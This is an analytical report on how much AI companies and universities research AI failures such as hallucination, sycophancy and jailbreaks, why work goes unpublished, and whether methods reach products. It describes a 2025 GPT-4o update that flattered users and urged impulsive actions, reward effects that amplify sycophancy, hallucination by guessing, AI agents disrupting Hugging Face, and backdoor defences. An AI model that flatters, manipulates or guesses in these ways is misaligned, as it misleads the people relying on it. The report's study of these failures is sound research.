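Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined three developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv for papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper counted if a company had posted it on its site or if the first author worked for one of the three. They found 80 and put each under the approach that fitted it best:

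| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's preferences, including on tasks people struggle to judge) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how models reason internally) | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous capabilities) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI (getting models to report their beliefs accurately) | 3 |
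| Safety by design (for example, formal proofs of how a system will behave) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
| Model organisms (building small examples of misbehaviour to study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

None of these approaches corresponds exactly to hallucination, sycophancy or jailbreaks. Delaney and colleagues also left out research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, where most people encounter those failures.

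An earlier version of the study had only 61 papers because faulty code had left out some relevant arXiv papers. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, still gives that number on its summary page, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The error also affected which topics looked neglected. The earlier version found no papers for three of the eleven approaches, while the corrected one found none for two.

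Strauss and colleagues used a much broader definition, covering research on the safety and reliability of AI products both before and after release. They found 1,178 such papers among 9,439 on generative AI. Five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) contributed 383, and six universities contributed 795. These made up 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The "All Generative AI" row in one of the study's tables excludes the safety papers, so using it as the denominator would wrongly give 18% for the companies.

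The 1,178 papers don't include all the work on hallucination or sycophancy. To enter the set, a paper had to contain a general term such as "safety", "evaluation" or "alignment", and a language model then had to classify it as being about safety or reliability. The list of terms didn't include "hallucination", "sycophancy" or "jailbreak". The separate keyword search of all the generative-AI papers put hallucination under accuracy and sycophancy under behaviour. Only 55% of the accuracy papers and 38% of the behaviour papers also counted as safety and reliability research.

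After fractional counting, the companies' output in these groups was small:

| Keyword group | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6% of all company papers) | 28 (0.8% of all university papers) |
| Behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in real use. Their figures support this better for misinformation and medicine than for hallucination, since the share of papers about accuracy is about twice as large for companies as for universities. The six company papers in the behaviour group may not all be about sycophancy, since the group also covers other topics.

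Even counts of published work depend on the database. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own websites, which raised Anthropic's count from zero to 62. They did not do the same for Meta and say that their sample probably understates its research.

### Work that exists without papers

Content filters provide fairly direct evidence of unpublished work. AI companies use them to block harmful requests and responses, so they are one of the main defences against jailbreaks. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, and none seems to be about chatbot filters. Judging by their titles, two are about reviewing advertisements on Google, one is about moderating open-source software projects, and one is about helping people recognise toxic posts.

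Strauss and colleagues describe such safeguards as "virtually unresearched", but someone had to design and test the filters companies now use. A paper count can miss that work, along with the work behind product decisions such as OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. System cards, which are developers' reports on their models' tests and safeguards, may describe some filters, but Strauss and colleagues excluded those reports.

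### Safety's share of company publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. He used a language model to estimate from each item's title alone whether it was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

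Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. Finke called the fall "very robust", but suggested that it might reflect Anthropic's capabilities teams starting to publish more rather than a move away from safety research.

When Finke reposted the analysis on a discussion forum, one of the replies pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which his program had not searched. If more of Anthropic's safety work moved there over time, the share of safety work on the main site would fall even if the company did as much of it as before. Finke agreed that a second version should include the alignment site.

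Finke counted a post on a company's front page the same as an entry in a list of papers, although the post is a bigger event, and he considered this the main fault in the analysis. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

A commenter argued that companies publish little of their work on their most advanced language models, so no collection of public documents can show what fraction of that work is about safety. Finke said he would have expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter replied that companies rarely share research that would improve these models, although many still publish safety work, including some that is commercially useful. The commenter is unnamed, but the claims fit the press reports on publication rules.

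If companies do publish more of their safety work than of their other work, safety's share of publications overstates its share of research. Suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and 900 others, and publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others:

**safety's share of publications = 50 ÷ (50 + 90) = 36%**

Safety would be only 10% of the company's work. If the company then started publishing a fifth of its other projects, safety's share of publications would fall to 22% (50 ÷ 230), even if nobody changed what they worked on. A fall like the one Finke found at Anthropic could therefore come entirely from a change in what the company publishes.

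### Why companies hold work back

Competition is the best-documented reason companies leave work unpublished. Big technology companies used to attract academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the leading AI companies were now asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

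In April 2025 the *Financial Times* described the change at Google DeepMind in more detail. It had spoken to seven current and former scientists there, who said that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, which describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would now release the transformer research, which introduced the design behind today's language models.

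The rules seem to especially affect research on failures. Former researchers said the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The work on Google's models could include papers measuring how often Gemini models hallucinate or how easily users can jailbreak them. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at the company say they have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish.

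Google DeepMind disputed the suggestion that it was turning away from publication. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the company said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' contribution to the wider field. The allegations come from a few people, most of them anonymous, so they are good evidence that the rules became stricter but weak evidence of how many papers the company stopped.

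If a company puts a six-month embargo on a steady stream of papers, its paper count halves for the first twelve months. After that, the yearly count returns to its previous level, with each paper appearing six months late. A paper that fails an internal review, by contrast, may never appear.

In Strauss and colleagues' data, Google DeepMind's output fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest competition and the laboratory's growing focus on products as causes. But output also fell notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have much less reason to hide research from competitors, so some of the fall could come from gaps in the data for recent papers. Such gaps don't as easily explain why the fall was steeper at Google DeepMind.

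Companies may also withhold research because of legal risk. Strauss and colleagues argue that internal records could expose a company to liability by revealing bias, leaks of private data or manipulative behaviour. They point to lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company facing such lawsuits has a clear reason not to publish a study of how its product affects vulnerable users. However, this argument is based on incentives, and they don't identify a paper that a company withheld because of a lawsuit.

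A company may have good security reasons to withhold research it would like to publish. Delaney and colleagues note that details of a defence can help people defeat it, and that some safety research could affect national security if foreign governments obtained it. They consider interpretability research fairly unproblematic to publish but say some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. Their count of 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers may therefore exaggerate the difference in effort between the two. Some work also stays internal because writing a paper takes time.

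Companies can also influence what outsiders publish about them. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), from October 2026, summarises a Reuters report on the outside experts who test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though it says they choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says it doesn't demand full control over the text but usually removes confidential information. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of one report, about an incident in which AI agents disrupted the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

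### Disclosure about the models themselves

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

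Both changes partly reflect differences in how the team scored companies and which companies it included. In 2023 the team scored only information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the team revised the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

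Scores for the same companies are more informative. Wan and colleagues list six that fell between 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

New entrants can't explain these falls, but the revised indicators could explain some of them. In 2025 the team also had to gather the information itself for some companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, so these two may have lost points because the team missed facts that they would have included in their own reports.

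Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report well after releasing the model. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (April 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's latest AI Index that the most advanced models are now the least transparent.

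None of this measures what share of their research companies publish. A company could say nothing about its training data and still publish many papers on jailbreaks. But companies can explain in technical reports how they reduced a failure, so their work is harder to trace when those reports are late or missing.

### How much the unpublished share matters

A paper's worth of work is the amount that would have produced one paper if the company had published it. The amount behind a visible count is:

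**total work = papers published ÷ share published**

If companies publish 80% of their work on a failure, 100 papers stand for 125 papers' worth. If they publish 20%, the same 100 papers stand for 500. These percentages are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, not estimates. Applying them to the company papers in the accuracy and behaviour groups gives:

| Share published | Work behind 100 papers | Work behind the 24 accuracy papers | Work behind the 6 behaviour papers |
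|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 200 | 48 | 12 |
| 20% | 500 | 120 | 30 |

If the companies publish the same share of their accuracy work as of their behaviour work, they do four times as much work on accuracy as on behaviour. If they publish 80% of their accuracy work and 20% of their behaviour work, they do the same amount of each, equivalent to 30 papers. If those percentages are reversed, they do sixteen times as much work on accuracy as on behaviour.

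The companies' share of the work is uncertain too. Their 24 papers on accuracy represent between 30 and 120 papers' worth of work. If universities publish everything, their 28 papers represent 28 papers' worth, and the companies' share of the work is between 52% and 81%, compared with 46% of the published papers.

### Why the share published probably changes

A constant share published, like constant recall, would leave the trend in the counts correct. If the share changes, we have to correct for it:

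**growth factor of work = growth factor of papers ÷ growth factor of the share published**

For example, if the number of papers rises by 20% while the share of work that gets published falls from 40% to 30%, the work has grown by 60% (1.2 ÷ 0.75 = 1.6), three times as much as the paper count.

Google DeepMind's new rules and the movement of researchers between companies are both reasons to think that the unpublished share has changed. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff through public information. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If a researcher moves from a company that publishes half of her kind of work to one that publishes a quarter, she publishes half as many papers for the same effort.

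Staff numbers are a partial check on paper counts. According to Zeki, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI would have to nearly double its papers every year to keep the same number per person. If it published a constant number, an outsider might wrongly conclude that its research effort was flat. These figures cover all research and advanced engineering, including work on products, and the safety teams could have grown at a different rate.

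The share could fall further if companies keep their most capable systems internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. Outsiders couldn't test an internal model, so any research on its failures would have to come from the company or people it had chosen.

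Other pressures favour publication. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose information about the risks of their most advanced models. Delaney and colleagues also argue that a good safety record helps a company attract staff and customers, which gives it a reason to publish safety research that reflects well on it. Research that exposes a weakness in a current product brings less of that benefit and more commercial and legal risk. Companies could therefore publish a growing share of their interpretability research and a shrinking share of their research on hallucination in their own chatbots. Paper counts would then make it look as though effort had moved from hallucination to interpretability, even if it had not.

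## How much of the paper volume is duplicated or inflated?

No one seems to have measured how many papers on AI failures repeat earlier work. The closest figure comes from biomedical research, where an audit found that about 12% of a set of similar studies were redundant. AI writing tools also seem to raise output per author, by 7% to 25% according to the more careful of the estimates described earlier.

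A team that unknowingly duplicates another team's idea still spends the time, so its paper is a fair sign of effort but a poor sign of progress. Counting a paper that software drafted in an afternoon, however, overstates the effort behind it.

### Repetition and replication

An independent replication adds evidence even though its idea isn't new. If a second team tests a published jailbreak defence and gets the same result, other researchers have more reason to trust the result.

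Other kinds of repetition add much less to the paper count. Two teams may build nearly identical benchmarks without knowing about each other, or several groups may survey the same literature. A team may also split one project into three papers to lengthen its publication list.

Suppose a failure class has 300 papers, and 60% of them repeat one of 20 ideas. Those 180 papers contain at most 20 distinct contributions. If each of the other 120 papers contains one, the total is:

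**120 + 20 = 140 distinct contributions at most**

The count overstates distinct contributions by a factor of at least 2.1. But if every paper took the usual amount of work, the effort was still that of 300 papers. If instead all 300 ideas were new but 100 of the papers took a tenth of the usual work, the effort would be that of 210 papers (200 + 10), and the count would overstate effort by 43%.

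### How much the papers overlap

Overlap is easiest to check in surveys, because anyone can compare their reference lists. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten recent surveys of one machine-learning topic and found that any two shared, on average, about 60–70% of their references. Lin and colleagues suspect that some survey authors relied on language models, which tend to suggest the same prominent papers. However, careful authors surveying a small field will also cite many of the same papers. Only a comparison with older surveys could show whether AI tools increased the overlap.

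Surveys of hallucination overlap in content. Alansari and Luqman name seven earlier surveys of hallucination or closely related subjects. They say theirs differs by linking causes to the stages of a model's development, classifying detection and mitigation methods more finely, and covering more languages. But one of the earlier surveys had already sorted causes by stage, and Lamba and colleagues later organised their review around a model's life cycle. Alansari and Luqman's coverage of other languages looks more clearly new.

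Surveys can't inflate the hallucination count by much. Fifty surveys would make up less than 3% of the roughly 1,900 arXiv papers estimated earlier. Papers that repeat existing methods or benchmarks could inflate the count far more and are harder to detect.

The biomedical audit gives some idea of the possible scale of duplication. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit covered 3,465 studies based on NHANES, a public American health dataset, and identified 411 as effectively redundant. In a separate demonstration, researchers generated three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, and all three stayed below the warning thresholds of text-similarity checks.

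The 12% rate may not apply to research on AI failures. The audit covered studies of selected pairs of exposures and health outcomes, so two studies of the same pair in the same dataset are plainly similar. Defences against jailbreaks vary in how similar they are, so reviewers would have to decide how much similarity makes one redundant.

Software that compares texts doesn't show how many papers are duplicates either, because two papers on hallucination can use the same terms to test different ideas. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared random pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025 and found that computer-science papers became steadily more alike in their words and technical terms. They attribute this trend, which began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021, to the field's concentration on subjects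 such as deep learning.

Biomedical papers also seemed to become more alike after 2022. Most of that change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms, including wording about licences and authors' roles. Anyone who searches for duplicates by comparing texts would need to remove such wording first.

### Is anyone verifying the results?

Repeated work would be less wasteful if it tested earlier findings. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for independent verification in a pilot sample of ten papers. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

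Ten papers can't establish that verification is absent from the field. Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0–27.8%. When a sample contains no positive cases, the upper limit of this type of interval is:

**upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (number of papers + 3.84)**

Navaie concludes that verification can't be common. That is reasonable if the sample is representative, but even if 10% of papers in the field cited verification, a random sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Navaie and a second coder are now coding at least 30 papers. If none of 30 cited verification, the upper limit on the share of papers that do would fall to about 11%.

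Another weakness of the pilot is that Navaie coded all ten papers alone, although Navaie's proposed code of practice would require independent verification. The measure also depends on what each paper cites, and other teams usually attempt replications after publication. The pilot therefore suggests that authors seldom have their central claims checked before publication, but it reveals little about whether anyone tests those claims later.

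### What inconsistent testing does to a literature

The results of repeated tests are also hard to combine if every team tests differently. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a backdoor can make an image classifier give the wrong answer whenever a small patch appears in a picture.

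Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, simple images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. The five most commonly tested attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Fewer than half of the papers reported the model's accuracy on normal inputs, so readers often couldn't tell whether a defence had reduced it.

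Abad and colleagues overstate one weakness when they say in their introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it. About 58% of the papers in their own data consider such an attacker.

They then retested 16 defences (15 according to another passage) against five attacks, using four model designs and three datasets. A good defence keeps the model accurate on clean images and lets few attacks succeed. The best overall performer was different on each dataset:

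| Dataset | Best defence overall | Accuracy on clean images | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PDB | About 99% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | NAD | Mid-60s to mid-70s (%) on three of the four designs | About 25% |
| ImageNet-1K | Metasift | About 66–80% | 1% or fewer |

On ImageNet-1K, every defence except Metasift either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy. NAD, the best performer on CIFAR-100, was in the second group. On CIFAR-100, Metasift stopped the hardest attacks only by cutting accuracy to single digits.

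All 183 papers could therefore report their results honestly without showing which defences improve on the others. The retest gives a better comparison, and its successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. A paper count gives it the same weight as a paper that tests a new defence only on MNIST.

Abad and colleagues chose defences with working public code and favoured ones that were easy to integrate, so the 16 defences aren't a random sample. They tested only image models, and defences for language models may perform better or worse.

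### When parallel work is worthwhile

Having several teams work on the same problem can be efficient when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Suppose there are 20 ways to reduce hallucination, each with an independent 10% chance of working. If 20 teams try one each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A single team would need up to 20 times as long to try them all.

This argument supports trying many approaches more than trying one approach many times. If all 20 teams choose the same approach and it is unsound, they all fail, so the chance of success can't exceed 10%.

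Some repetition still helps, because a team can fail even when its idea is sound. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being sound, and each team that tries a sound idea has a 50% chance of making it work. One team then has a 5% chance of success, and with four teams the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.4%. Going from four teams to nine, the average number of papers for each of the 20 ideas in the earlier example, would add only about 0.6 percentage points.

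Teams that unknowingly repeat one another's work can also confirm a result, but this is useful only if their tests are comparable. The backdoor literature suggests that they often aren't.

### Papers that take less work

AI tools can raise the number of papers per unit of effort by speeding up literature searches, coding, drafting and replies to reviewers. The gain seems to depend partly on how hard it is for someone to write in English. In the original study by Kusumegi and colleagues, after authors adopted AI tools, their arXiv output rose by 43.0% for those with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 23.7% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If that difference is real, AI tools inflate paper counts more for topics that attract many non-native English speakers.

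Both figures rely on the dating rule that Renault and colleagues criticised, based on an author's first flagged paper. When Renault and colleagues flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find" instead, they found about the same rise in output as with the AI detector. In their simple model, the size of the false rise depends only on the share of papers flagged:

**false growth factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share of papers flagged)**

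The detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its looser setting, enough to produce a false rise in output of about 17%. Kusumegi and colleagues replied by comparing the detector with random flags at the same rate. Output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the detector's flags than with random ones, and about 20% higher at a stricter setting that flagged 5.4% of papers. The false rise probably accounts for a good part of the original estimate, but not all of it.

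Other studies link AI use to higher output. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), a ten-percentage-point rise in the AI-written share of an author's text was associated with about 0.25–0.35 more papers. This could also be because authors who were already becoming more productive adopted the tools more readily.

Counts of papers on AI failures may be more inflated than most. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates how much text AI tools had modified in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. The estimates grew most and fastest in computer science, and were higher in crowded research areas and for first authors who often posted preprints. Hallucination and jailbreaks are popular subjects in computer science, so papers on them may contain more AI-modified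 text than most.

Wang and colleagues describe an automated system that generated 166 whole papers on 67 topics in AI and machine learning. Reviewers scored 140 of them on a scale like the ICLR conference's. The average score was 3.17, and only 11.4% of the papers averaged a six. Papers this weak may not get into conferences, but they could still enter a count that includes preprints.

The effect on total volume is harder to determine. Bekkerman and colleagues found that growth in computer-science papers sped up after 2022, which they associate with language models. But in the earlier breakdown of arXiv's growth, additional authors accounted for nearly all of the increase from 2022 to 2025. Papers that take little effort to write may therefore have added only modestly to the total so far, even if some individuals now publish much more.

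### Machine-written surveys and arXiv's rule

Surveys are especially easy to automate because they don't require experiments. Lin and colleagues searched the titles of arXiv's computer-science papers from 2020 to 2024 for words such as "survey", "review" and "taxonomy", and found 10,063. The yearly number and the papers' average score on an AI-text detector both rose faster from around 2022–2023. More authors were also posting over three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators.

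This suggests that some surveys are machine-written, but it doesn't show how many. A growing field needs more surveys anyway, AI-text detectors make mistakes, and a search for "review" can also return research papers about code review. Lin and colleagues give a clearer example of redundancy. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, appeared within about a month.

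Lin and colleagues also warn that repetitive surveys can lead researchers to assume a topic is already well studied. A failure class could then look less neglected than it is because many surveys summarise the same few studies.

In 2025, arXiv began requiring authors to have computer-science review articles and position papers peer-reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before submitting them to arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv would "no longer accept" these papers, which overstates the change.

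The rule should keep many low-effort surveys out of arXiv counts, but it may also delay good surveys by months. Researchers comparing the number of hallucination papers on arXiv before and after the change would need to exclude review articles and position papers from both periods.

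## Do published methods become fixes in deployed systems?

Some published methods probably become fixes in deployed systems, but no one seems to have measured how many. A deployed fix is a change to a product in use that reduces a failure, whether or not anyone wrote a paper about it. The best-documented case is sycophancy in ChatGPT. Researchers had been publishing measurements of it for more than two years when OpenAI released an update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

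### From a paper to a product

A method usually has to get through about six steps to become a lasting fix, and some methods drop out at each one:

| Step | What can stop a method |
|---|---|
| First result on a small or open model | It works only on the researchers' own test |
| Reproduction at scale | The effect shrinks on a larger model |
| Check for side effects | The model becomes less accurate or refuses too much |
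| Cost | Each answer takes too much computing power |
| Release | Other changes cancel the benefit, or nobody tests for the failure |
| Monitoring | The failure returns in situations that the tests didn't cover |

If half the methods that reached each step passed it, about 1.6% would pass all six (0.5⁶). If 80% passed each step, about a quarter would pass all six. These rates are invented, but they show how a large literature could produce few fixes even if no single step were especially hard.

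Researchers outside the big companies mostly test methods on small or openly available models, because they can retrain those. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size. A remedy strong enough for a small model may therefore be too weak for a large one.

Side effects can keep a method out of deployed systems even if it works as claimed. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, recent studies found that training techniques meant to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

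Developers will sometimes spend a lot of compute on a safeguard if they think the risk is serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, at "significant compute cost". A method that makes every answer slightly more honest may be harder to justify if it needs as much compute.

### How sycophancy reached ChatGPT

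Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in an early paper in 2022. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues identified human ratings as a likely partial cause, and Wei and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by training models on synthetic examples.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

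OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to expand its evaluations. It didn't name a test that it had lacked. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more specific about the checks before release:

| Check | What happened with the April update |
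|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a release | These focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

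OpenAI released the update because trial users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It was already researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made that research part of its release process, so even its in-house research had not reached its product.

OpenAI also had a written rule against the behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. A lack of published research or stated goals therefore doesn't explain the failure. By OpenAI's account, the causes were a missing test and the decision to trust the user trial over the experts' doubts.

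A test from the earlier literature might have caught only part of the problem. OpenAI said the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, as well as flatter them. Testing whether a model gives in to users on factual questions might not reveal those behaviours, especially if false agreement and excessive praise are separate inside the model, as the research described earlier suggests.

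#### Harmless changes that combine badly

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have increased sycophancy when combined. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, the score a model is trained to increase. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues provide the mathematics for this kind of failure. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If training pushes only weakly towards higher rewards, their result can be written as:

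**change in the chance of agreeing ≈ training pressure × p × (1 − p) × reward gap**

Here *p* is the chance that the model agreed with the user before this training, and the reward gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. With *p* at 0.2, a training pressure of 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, the chance of agreeing rises from 20% to 24%. If the model was already almost certain to correct the user, *p* is close to zero and the chance barely changes.

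Whether changes to a reward make it favour agreement over correction depends on how strongly it favoured correction before. Suppose it favoured correction by 0.2 points, and each of three changes moves it 0.1 points towards agreement. With any one change, the reward still favours correction, so testing that change alone would not reveal a problem. With all three, it favours agreement by 0.1 points. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check whether this happened with GPT-4o.

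Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Their 2026 paper cites OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, so a failure in a product also contributed to the research.

#### What developers report now

After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases.

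Later results suggest that OpenAI made progress. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark tracker page, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering. Lower scores are better, and the two GPT-5 scores are 64% and 72% below GPT-4o's. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports an improvement on emotional reliance, which it tests in long simulated conversations. This was one of the subjects it had been researching in 2025 without testing for it before release.

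The Claude Opus 4.5 system card lists sycophancy among the behaviours Anthropic investigated. In a 2026 card, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The term suggests the opposite fault, a model that is too discouraging, which a test that measured only flattery would miss.

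These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also don't show whether the improvements came from published methods, internal work or better training data.

### Hallucination and the tests that reward guessing

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues proposed a fix that would change how tests score answers. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

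They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, *t*, and deducting points for mistakes:

**penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)**

A wrong answer loses three points when the threshold is 0.75. The model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing (0.3 − 0.7 × 3), so it should answer "I don't know". The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as two points, and the journal version corrects it to three.

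#### Did the tests change?

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the preprint gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again found that only WildBench gave any credit in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

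This is weak evidence that nothing changed in the meantime, because the journal version seems to cover the same ten benchmarks as the preprint. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a review from November 2025, names eight widely cited benchmarks with the same flaw, but all eight are also on the preprint's list.

Some newer tests distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. One, which the *Nature* paper cites, gives a point for a correct answer and deducts a point for a wrong one. But these are additional tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues had called for changes to the main benchmarks.

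#### Why a working method might not be adopted

For the *Nature* paper, the researchers tested a simple remedy on four leading models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer.

The paper reports accuracy and a net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers:

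| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in three models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5, but accuracy also fell in all four, by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who judges models by accuracy would reject this remedy, while one who adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts a point for each wrong one would adopt it for every model. The remedy also requires three model calls per question instead of one.

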